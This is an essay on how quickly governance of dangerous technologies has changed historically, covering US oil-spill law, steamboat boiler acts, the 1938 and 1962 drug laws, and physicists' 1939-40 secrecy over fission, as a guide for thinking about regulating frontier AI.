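# How fast the governance of dangerous technology has changed, and what that implies for AI

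## What a shift in governance is and how to time it

A governance regime is the set of laws, agencies, technical standards and professional habits that determine how people may develop and use a technology. In civil aviation, for example, the regime includes pilot licensing, aircraft certification, accident investigation and established customs. Regimes mostly change slowly, but occasionally a government, an industry or a group of scientists has rewritten one within months, usually after an accident or a political shock. This history can inform estimates of how quickly states could bring frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them) under strict safety rules if they wanted to. Those estimates depend heavily on what counts as a change of regime and which events mark its start and end.

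The term "regime" comes from international relations. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the parties' expectations converge. Principles are beliefs about fact, cause and right conduct. Norms set out rights and obligations, rules prescribe or forbid specific acts, and procedures are the usual ways of making collective choices. Krasner treats new rules and procedures as changes within a regime, and only new principles or norms as a change of regime.

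### Halts, new rules and safety-first governance

People often use "changing the rules" to describe different kinds of events. One is a moratorium, in which researchers or firms stop an activity for a time, by agreement among themselves or because a government orders it. A moratorium can begin within days, but once it lapses, everyone's rights and duties are what they were before, unless somebody used the pause to write new ones. Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Keohane, separates regimes from one-off agreements, and a moratorium on its own belongs with the agreements.

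A new rule inside an old regime lasts longer. For example, a legislature may require factories to fit a filter or ships to carry more lifeboats. The starting presumption is still that a company may build and sell what it likes until an authority identifies a hazard and acts against it.

Safety-first governance reverses that presumption by requiring the developer to show that an activity is acceptably safe before it may go ahead. When evidence is missing, an activity that would have continued while regulators looked for proof of harm must instead wait while the developer looks for proof of safety. Krasner wrote about relations between states, not product safety, but moving the burden of proof is a change of norms in his terms because it changes who owes what to whom.

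It is not always obvious which kind of change has happened. Krasner's example is the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, whose members began to allow special treatment for developing countries. Industrial states described this as a temporary exception within the existing order, while Third World representatives described it as the start of a new order built on redistribution. Krasner concluded that observed behaviour alone cannot settle such a dispute.

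### The intervals

The *trigger event* is the accident, discovery or political shock after which a change of rules began in earnest. The *warning period* runs from the first credible public warning of a hazard to the trigger event. The *response time* runs from the trigger event to the adoption of a new rule or body. The *phase-in* runs from adoption until the rule takes full effect in practice.

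The record should also include *rollback*, the later weakening or repeal of a rule, because a law that passes quickly but lasts only five years may be worth less than a slower one that endures. Gradual weakening is hard to date, unlike repeal. Krasner considers a regime weakened when practice becomes less consistent with its rules. Governments that give spies diplomatic cover weaken the protection of envoys, but they do it secretly, which leaves the norm in place. Iran attacked the norm itself by backing the groups that seized American diplomats.

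### Oil spills in US waters, 1967 to 2015

American oil-spill law shows how much these intervals can differ. On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground and spilled 29 million gallons of crude oil, fouling the coasts of Britain and France. In January 1969 an offshore platform blew out in the Santa Barbara Channel, and people across the country saw pictures of the Californian beaches on television. In 1970 Congress responded with a statute that made spillers liable for cleanup costs, up to $14 million for a vessel. More statutes followed, each with its own fund and limits, and the states passed their own laws. To replace this patchwork, Congress asked the Attorney General to plan a single national system of liability and compensation. He delivered the plan, with a draft bill, on 3 July 1975.

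Walter B. Jones, who chaired the House committee in charge, described the next fourteen years in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). The House passed a bill in five Congresses, once by 322 to 59 and once by 288 to 11. The Senate passed one twice. None became law, chiefly because the two chambers could not agree whether the federal system should override state liability laws and state cleanup funds. In 1986 Congress enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for the national fund, but it would take effect only if the rest of the law followed. Jones was a sponsor arguing for his own bill, so his account may be too critical of the Senate. But *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, a legal analysis of the eventual Act, also identifies the dispute over state law as the obstacle, and concludes that a comprehensive statute was unlikely before the spill.

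Jones introduced yet another version on 16 March 1989. Eight days later the *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. According to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the House passed the bill that November by 375 to 5, both chambers approved the final text without a dissenting vote, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990.

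Section 4115, the best-known part of the Act, required tankers to have double hulls, which put two plates of steel with a space between them, rather than a single plate, between the oil and the sea. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) sets out the timetable. For new ships, the rule applied to any building contract placed after 30 June 1990, seven weeks before the President signed the Act. Existing ships without double hulls had to retire at ages that fell year by year. A single-hulled tanker of 30,000 gross tons or more could sail until it was 28 years old under the 1995 limit, but only until it was 23 under the 2000 limit. Plain single-hulled tankers of 5,000 gross tons or more lost access to US waters after 2010, except those unloading at deepwater ports or into smaller vessels offshore, which had until 1 January 2015. Ships with a double bottom or double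 sides could also run until 2015.

| What the clock measures | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning period, counted from the *Torrey Canyon* | March 1967 | March 1989 | 22 years |
| Warning period, counted from the Attorney General's plan | July 1975 | March 1989 | almost 14 years |
| Response time | March 1989 | August 1990 | 17 months |
| Phase-in, double hulls on newly ordered ships | August 1990 | August 1990 | none |
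| Phase-in, end of single-hulled tankers | August 1990 | January 2015 | 24 years |
| First warning to full effect | March 1967 | January 2015 | almost 48 years |

So the same reform took 17 months if we measure how fast Congress could act once it was willing, or nearly half a century if we measure how long the coast went without the full protection of the rule. Other parts of the Act had their own phase-in periods. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* added up the deadlines for emergency plans and estimated that the first ship with an approved plan would sail in about August 1993, three years after the signing.

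Because the phase-in was long, single-hulled tankers were still trading legally in 2004, when one of them, the *Athos I*, hit a submerged anchor in the Delaware River and spilled more than 263,000 gallons, according to NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014). The slow phase-in also makes it harder to judge whether the law worked. The National Research Council found no spill of more than a million gallons from a tanker or barge in US waters between 1991 and 1995, the first such gap in records going back to 1973. Yet it concluded that the hull rule could not be the reason, because the retirements had barely begun. It estimated from theoretical analysis of ship designs that double hulls would eventually prevent four in five spills from collisions and groundings.

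The 2015 deadline was not rolled back. Congress had also told the Coast Guard to protect the sea from the old ships until then, as far as was economically and technologically feasible. The Coast Guard's operating rules did not take effect until November 1996, and in January 1997 it decided that no structural changes were feasible and required none. The Council did not assess that finding, so it is hard to say whether the Coast Guard weakened the duty or the changes really were infeasible.

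The double-hull requirement was mostly a new rule inside an old regime, because Congress chose a design and told shipowners to use it. One small part was safety-first governance. Builders of vessels under 5,000 gross tons could use a different containment system if the Secretary of Transportation determined that it would prevent spills as effectively as a double hull. By 1998 the Secretary had not approved any alternative systems.

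### Why rules stand still and then move

Political scientists have several explanations for a pattern of fourteen idle years and seventeen busy months. In a 1984 book, John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems that compete for attention, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the national mood and the party balance. A major change becomes possible when the three meet in a "window of opportunity", or policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention also moves on too fast for officials to design a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist already.

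The oil bill fits this well, including its failures. By 1989 the text had been through seven Congresses and the tax was already law. The bill had lost its place in 1980, when another disaster turned Congress's attention to hazardous waste. Toxic waste had contaminated the ground at Love Canal, a residential area in New York State. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions from a joint bill and passed the waste provisions, which took over the oil fund's nickname, "Superfund".

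Kingdon used the phrase "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem forward, and Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to study. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, that does harm or reveals the possibility of harm to a definable place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. The event is only "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will get. Birkland contrasts the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, whose damage was highly visible, with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which had intangible effects, fell into an already polarised argument and led to less concrete results.

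*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adds two qualifications. First, slow hazards such as pandemics have no single moment of alarm, because the evidence builds up over weeks or months. Second, research on floods and similar disasters suggests that a window usually opens after repeated events and seldom after an isolated one. The choice of a trigger event is therefore partly a matter of convention, even for a date as clear as 24 March 1989. NOAA's timeline lists ten more spills before the Act became law, including three within two days in June 1989, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in Texas.

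Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that policy normally moves in small steps because negative feedback damps each push for change. Occasionally positive feedback takes over, so that each change makes the next one easier, and policy shifts rapidly. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, True, Jones and Baumgartner review the evidence for this. In an article on civilian nuclear power, Baumgartner and Jones explained the mechanism in terms of image and venue. An industry with a favourable public image can settle into a stable arrangement with the institutions that oversee it. Its opponents look for another venue, and if the industry's image worsens there, the arrangement can collapse quickly. On this view, a disaster affects policy more by bringing new participants into the decision than by the harm it does.

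In 1980, David Collingridge explained why even a willing government finds it hard to time its control of a technology. While a technology is young, people could still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Only the second difficulty applied to tankers. The harms of spilled oil were plain by 1967, but the fleet was already in service and its hulls were hard to convert. According to NOAA, the phase-out was gradual because retiring the ships faster would have disrupted world shipping.

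Collingridge himself proposed ways round the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect these proposals. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, tests the dilemma against forty years of experience and finds it real but less disabling than its strongest version implies. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing a known pollutant, and regulators then don't need to wait to learn more before acting. According to the article, the hardest risks to control are those that arise from newly identified mechanisms, depend on how people respond to an innovation, or come from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities.

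### The choice of cases

The cases in the following sections come from industry, nuclear technology and biotechnology, and span the early nineteenth century to 2026. In each, people feared large-scale loss of life or damage well beyond the technology's users, and the written record is good enough to date the warnings, the rules and their outcomes. Some cases were chosen because governance changed quickly, and others because change stalled or failed.

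They are still famous cases, which makes them a poor sample. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a journal article on the Act, describes a recurring pattern of crisis and legislation: Love Canal led to the Superfund law, the Bhopal chemical disaster to a law on emergency planning, and the *Exxon Valdez* to the Oil Pollution Act. Every crisis on that list produced a statute. The list omits three large spills that happened while the oil bill was before Congress or between drafts, none of which got it passed: the *Argo Merchant*, which leaked some 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket from December 1976; the *Amoco Cadiz*, which spilled six times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* when it was lost off Brittany in 1978; and the Ixtoc I well, which spilled more than eleven times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* in the Gulf of Mexico from June 1979. A reader who knew only about the *Exxon Valdez* would conclude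 that a large spill brings a law within a year and a half.

The bias also runs the other way, because hazards that engineers or officials fixed before anyone died had no trigger event and often no written history. Famous cases can therefore show how a fast change works, including who had to agree and what had to be ready, but not how likely the next disaster is to cause one. Estimating that likelihood requires counting the disasters that led to no change as well. Statistical tests of whether disasters change policy attempt to do this.

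## Steamboats and medicines, 1816 to 1962

Steamboat boilers had been killing Americans for 22 years when Congress passed its first boiler safety law in 1838. That law did so little that Congress passed another in 1852. Dozens of boats blew up between the two laws, while Congress made only minor changes to the rules. Including steamboats therefore helps correct for histories that list only the disasters that led to major laws. Congress passed laws on medicines within months of a disaster in both 1938 and 1962, although most of what it enacted in 1962 had little to do with the disaster.

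### Boiler explosions and the first federal research grant

The first deadly steamboat explosion came on 9 June 1816, when a boiler on the *Washington* burst near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded nearly all of the crew, according to *The Future Of An Explosion*, a history in the magazine *Invention & Technology*. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people nationwide from 1816 to 1848. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite that estimate and explain why most explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during a stop to save time, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. As the water level fell, the fire weakened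 the exposed metal. Steamboat men knew that explosions were linked to low water, but not why.

Remedies were proposed almost from the start. In 1817 a panel appointed by the Philadelphia city council recommended testing boilers under pressure and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The council forwarded the advice to the state legislature, which ignored it. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but each state's law applied only to travel within its borders. Congress had the power to regulate navigation between the states, as the Supreme Court had confirmed in *Gibbons v. Ogden* in 1824. That year the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House discussed banning high-pressure engines, then dropped the idea.

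On 24 February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis, killing about 60. Congress again passed no safety rule, but the House told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham learned from a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying explosions but lacked money for experiments. He agreed to fund them, at an estimated cost of about $1,500. Historians generally consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

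Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, supervised the work. His team built a small glass boiler to watch the water and steam, and a larger iron one for harder tests. They found that injecting cold water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further. Many engineers had believed that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. The team also disproved a theory that water broke down inside the boiler into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. In a quarry outside the city, they gradually raised the pressure in test boilers until the boilers burst, which showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden surge in pressure. A second group measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

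The Institute sent its reports to the House in 1836 and 1837. It recommended inspecting and certifying boilers, setting minimum standards for equipment and staff, and penalizing violations. Congress did not take up the proposals immediately. Few people on the rivers read the findings, since the main report had a separate print run of only 500 copies. Langlois and colleagues note that participants in later debates were still confused about why boilers exploded. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a new study containing long extracts from the Institute's work.

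### The Act of July 1838

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, at the urging of President Martin Van Buren, but the House would not act on it. On 25 April the *Moselle* exploded just above Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues give 151 deaths, but Invention & Technology gives more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors, which implies a higher toll. Within weeks a boiler burst on the *Pulaski*, bound from Charleston to Baltimore, and according to the first reports, only 15 of more than 200 people were saved. An observer quoted by Brockmann described southern members of Congress, who had friends on board, as looking "sad and solemn". The bill became law on 7 July, after both explosions and 73 days after the first.

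The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* gave owners until 1 October to obtain new licences. It required hulls to be inspected every year and boilers every six months. The owner applied to a federal district judge, who appointed an inspector, and the owner paid the inspector $5. Langlois and colleagues note that these fees were the inspectors' only income, and that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

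The Act gave even an honest inspector little guidance. It required him to state whether in his opinion the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but set no test and no limit on pressure. An inspector who only looked at a boiler could easily miss a weakness that a pressure test would reveal. The owner had to give the certificate to the customs collector to get a licence, yet the Act did not require the collector to refuse a boat with a bad report. Owners also had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", but no official examined or licensed the engineers.

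Congress relied instead on punishment after the event. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In civil suits, courts were to presume that an explosion was caused by negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. The 1838 Act also did not address the danger of boilers running low on water while boats were stopped. It required crews to open the safety valve, which limited the pressure but did not refill the boiler. A failed bill of 1832 would have required a proper water supply during stops.

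### The Act of 1852

Complaints about the law began almost at once, and by March 1840 a Senate committee was considering whether to amend it. The committee's report, in the records of the U.S. Congress, describes the argument against regulation, which was that owners and crews would not neglect safety, since accidents cost owners money and put crews' lives at risk. The committee answered that most boats belonged to groups of investors who ran them through agents. Congress made minor changes in 1843, and a House committee reported a supplementary bill, *H. R. 254*, in February 1848, but Congress did not fully replace the law until 1852.

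Accounts of the disasters that finally moved Congress to act give different death tolls. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) gives more than 700 deaths in steamboat disasters from 1847 to 1852. The traffic and accident tables compiled by Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1852 and about 1,050 from 1847 to 1852. The encyclopedia's figure probably includes deaths from fires or collisions, or deaths on other waters, and the Waterways Journal's figure looks too low.

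Western shipowners now wanted a better inspection system and supported licensing for engineers, perhaps because it would shift some of the cost of training and selecting them onto others. Eastern owners tended to oppose the bill. A supporter who was in Washington at the time wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that the bill's framers had wanted to cover ferries and canal boats, but dropped them because of opposition from "Mr. Vanderbilt and others". The bill passed with support from both parties and became law on 30 August 1852.

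The new Act was much closer to safety-first governance. It barred customs collectors from licensing a passenger steamer without satisfactory evidence that it met every requirement. The owner needed a certificate from two inspectors, one for the hull and one for the boilers, who had to swear that the vessel could run "without peril to life" from defects in its construction or condition. The inspectors drew government salaries and lost their posts if they took an extra fee. Owners still paid for inspection, but they paid the customs collector instead of the inspectors. Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the President with the Senate's advice, oversaw the local inspectors.

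Once a year, inspectors had to test each boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure above its working level. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure was one and a half times the permitted working pressure. A new boiler of the standard design, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it was tested at 165. The boiler also needed an adequate water supply "whether such vessel is in motion or not". Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, as the Philadelphia panel had proposed 35 years earlier. Engineers and pilots needed an annual licence, which inspectors could revoke for incompetence or negligence.

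The phase-in was short. Licensing powers took effect on the day the Act passed, the remaining rules applied on the main western rivers from 1 January 1853, and other districts had until March. In St. Louis, captains, pilots and engineers petitioned for more time because most boats still lacked the required lifeboats and valves. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported this and accused the petitioners of really wanting repeal. The law took effect on the rivers in January despite the petition.

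Langlois and colleagues provide the best evidence of what happened next. They divided explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying their yearly rates back by the traffic gives these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 0.25 |
| 1839–1845 | 61 | 450 | 0.08 |
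| 1846–1852 | 90 | 1,107 | 0.10 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 0.03 |

Explosions per mile were already falling before the 1838 Act, and 1838 was an unusually deadly year, so the drop afterwards does not by itself show that the Act worked. Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 Act after allowing for the trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They did find a large effect of the 1852 Act, equivalent to a fall of about two-thirds in explosions per person-mile beyond the existing trend. When they tested other start dates as a check, they found no significant effect for dates before 1852 and a weaker one for later dates.

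John Burke's 1966 history, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, presents the steamboat laws as the point when the country stopped relying on owners' self-interest to protect the public. Langlois and colleagues dispute his premise, arguing that boilers had become steadily safer without effective regulation, through better workmanship and equipment, and that federal research may have done more good than the rules. Just before the 1852 Act, many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped. This could account for some of the improvement credited to the Act.

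Their figures only partly support that argument. Explosions per mile fell throughout, but deaths per mile were higher in the seven years before the 1852 Act than in the seven years before that. They also projected the earlier trend forward and estimated that, without the Act, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. On this estimate, the Act sped up an improvement that would have continued without it, and probably saved several hundred lives.

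Inspection did not end the accidents. In 1853 a burst flue on the *New World* killed seven people on the Hudson. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* called the boat's engineer one of the most cautious in the country. Near the end of 1860, Scientific American reported that inspectors had counted 474 steamboat deaths nationally for that year. Collisions caused 308 of them, nearly all on the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan, and explosions caused 80. Another 45 people then died on the *H. R. W. Hill*. In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, badly overloaded with released Union prisoners, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,000 people.

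The inspection service lasted, and later Acts strengthened it, but one of its main technical projects failed. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) traces the history of the Evans safety guard, which used a metal alloy with a low melting point to warn of an overheating boiler. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats. Officials saw it as insurance against careless engineers, while the engineers called it a nuisance and resented losing control of their machinery. The guard apparently did not work well either, and the engineers' resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. Readers of a legislative history can easily miss this kind of rollback, because the statute stays in force while practitioners defeat one of the methods used to carry it out.

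### From labels to safety filings, 1906 to 1938

Federal control of medicines began with a much weaker rule than the one steamboat inspectors were applying by then. The *Federal Food and Drugs Act* (1906) prohibited adulterated or misbranded foods and drugs. Makers of medicines had to declare certain dangerous ingredients on the label, including alcohol, opium and cocaine, but did not have to test a product or ask permission to sell it. Officials who thought a drug broke the law had to prove it in court after the drug was on sale.

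Even the control of labels had gaps. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labelling covered a drug's identity and ingredients but not false claims that it cured disease. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false claims of cures, but only where the seller intended to defraud, so a seller who sincerely believed in a worthless remedy could still claim that it worked.

In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the Act. Officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the Act, had helped draft the bill. Makers of patent medicines and publishers who depended on their advertising fought it. Congress also argued about whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police drug advertisements. Revised versions of the bill stalled for more than four years.

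In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide. Sulfanilamide was one of the first effective drugs against bacterial infections, and doctors had been giving it as tablets and powder. To make a liquid version, the company's chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test its safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

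The FDA learned of the deaths in mid-October and sent inspectors across the country to recover the remaining bottles. It had no power to seize a drug merely because it was deadly, so it acted on the ground that the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and the product contained none. The FDA would have had no case under the 1906 Act if the company had called the product a "solution".

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, a little over eight months after the FDA heard of the deaths. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to file an application with evidence that the drug was safe under the conditions of use on its label. This requirement, the Act's main remedy, moved the burden of proof to the company. It was not in the 1933 bill, and legislators added it to the waiting bill only after the Elixir deaths. They had settled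 the advertising dispute in March 1938 by giving most of the regulation of advertising to the Federal Trade Commission.

The filing requirement took effect the day the Act was signed, while most of the Act took effect a year later. But a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected or extended the period. The company did not have to show that the drug worked, and drugs sold under the old law could generally stay on the market without filing.

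### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The next major change began in December 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired a subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, opened hearings on the drug industry's prices, profits and patents. Witnesses also described new drugs that companies promoted heavily with little evidence that they worked. In April 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that would have required companies to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and to prove that their drugs were effective. By June 1962 opponents on the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed the patent provisions and weakened much of the rest.

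A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Doctors also prescribed it for nausea in pregnancy. The company withdrew it in November 1961 after physicians linked it to severe malformations in newborns, especially missing or shortened limbs. The usual estimate is that it harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States. The William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA in September 1960, and the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, judged the safety evidence inadequate. Each time the company resubmitted, the 60-day review period restarted and Kelsey asked for more evidence. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962. By then it had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors as an "investigational" product, which the 1938 Act allowed with few controls. A small number of children affected by the drug were born in the United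 States.

On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal on its front page, and the national press then published photographs of affected children. Kefauver's bill regained momentum, and the Senate passed a strengthened version in August by 78 to 0. President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the *Post* story and almost three years after Kefauver's first hearing.

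The new law required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object. A company also had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. This requirement became the most important part of the law. It would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative but harmed the foetus. The safety rule of 1938 had already kept that drug off the American market, with help from a stubborn reviewer.

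Other clauses did respond to thalidomide. Companies had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and researchers generally had to obtain patients' consent. The law also ended automatic approval, which might have let thalidomide onto the market if the reviewer had been less persistent. Public alarm over thalidomide helped pass the efficacy rule too, but that rule addressed the complaints about worthless drugs that Kefauver's subcommittee had been hearing since 1959. The law did little about drug prices, Kefauver's original complaint.

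The efficacy rule also applied to drugs that had entered the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Congress gave manufacturers two years to find proof that these drugs worked. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and the Academy's expert panels had examined more than 3,000 products by 1969. Removing the ineffective ones took much longer. Manufacturers challenged the FDA's evidence standards in court until the Supreme Court largely upheld them in 1973. Meanwhile, a federal judge had ordered the agency to speed up. By 1984 the FDA had judged more than 1,000 products ineffective, and some cases were still open. Congress had responded in three months, but applying the rule to drugs already on sale took more than twenty years.

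### Peltzman's critique and the replies

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold in the United States. Companies had introduced about 41 a year from 1951 to 1962, but about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate that, without the law, introductions would have stayed near their old level, so he attributed practically the whole decline to the law.

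Peltzman then weighed this loss against the benefit of keeping useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that if the law was screening out bad drugs, doctors should have been more satisfied with the new drugs introduced after 1962 and kept prescribing them in larger quantities. He found little sign of this. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug spending.

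Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s, before the law passed, possibly because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. A simple count also gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a major advance, and FDA officials maintained that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Peltzman's measure of benefit also relies on doctors noticing which drugs work. The Academy's review suggests that they often did not, since many of the products that failed it had been selling for years.

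In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested the first of these objections by comparing the United States with Britain, which faced the same scientific difficulties but had looser controls. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and a good part of the decline that Peltzman measured had other causes. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also tightened its controls after thalidomide and companies in both countries sold to the same world market.

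Congress never repealed the efficacy requirement, but in 1997 it allowed the FDA to rely on a single well-controlled trial with supporting evidence, instead of the two trials the agency had usually asked for.

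## Control of atomic energy, 1939 to 1949

A few physicists tried to impose controls on atomic energy before anyone had built anything dangerous, whereas Congress had passed its laws on steamboats and medicines after people had died. The physicists failed in the spring of 1939 and succeeded in the summer of 1940. Within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States put the whole field under state ownership, but a parallel effort to place it under international control failed.

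### The physicists' attempt at secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to think about how to release the energy inside atomic nuclei. He realised that if a neutron struck a nucleus and made it emit two more, those two could strike further nuclei, starting a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists responded coolly. They suspected Szilard of wanting money, found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

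In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei split, or undergo fission, when neutrons strike them. Szilard, who now lived there, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that extremely dangerous bombs might be possible and said he might later send a cable proposing that everyone stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed and no cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

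The Columbia group had found the same thing independently and estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to hold back the group's papers. Their friends then telegraphed a full scheme to the French. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to join, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that secrecy could work.

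In early April, Joliot refused to withhold publication. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues did not expect every laboratory to keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of any withheld papers to reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American press release had added to their doubts by announcing that the Washington group had already made the French team's discovery. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. That paper led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began supporting nuclear research, and it may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

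When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard and Albert Einstein had already taken the steps that led to a federal uranium committee. When Szilard raised secrecy with the committee, the only response he got was an admiral's suggestion in April 1940 that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun keeping results secret one paper at a time. He held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. Two other unpublished results were probably more important. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed when a senior colleague made the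 same request. Later that year German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and abandoned it for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. The second result came from Louis Turner at Princeton, who worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay his paper.

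In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed an article by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step towards plutonium without seeing its relevance to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just persuaded the National Research Council to form a committee on publications, and took charge of its work on uranium. He asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited group. He promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date, so that they would not lose credit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially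 on a war basis". The system was still working when researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium that December. They sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details stayed out of print until after the war.

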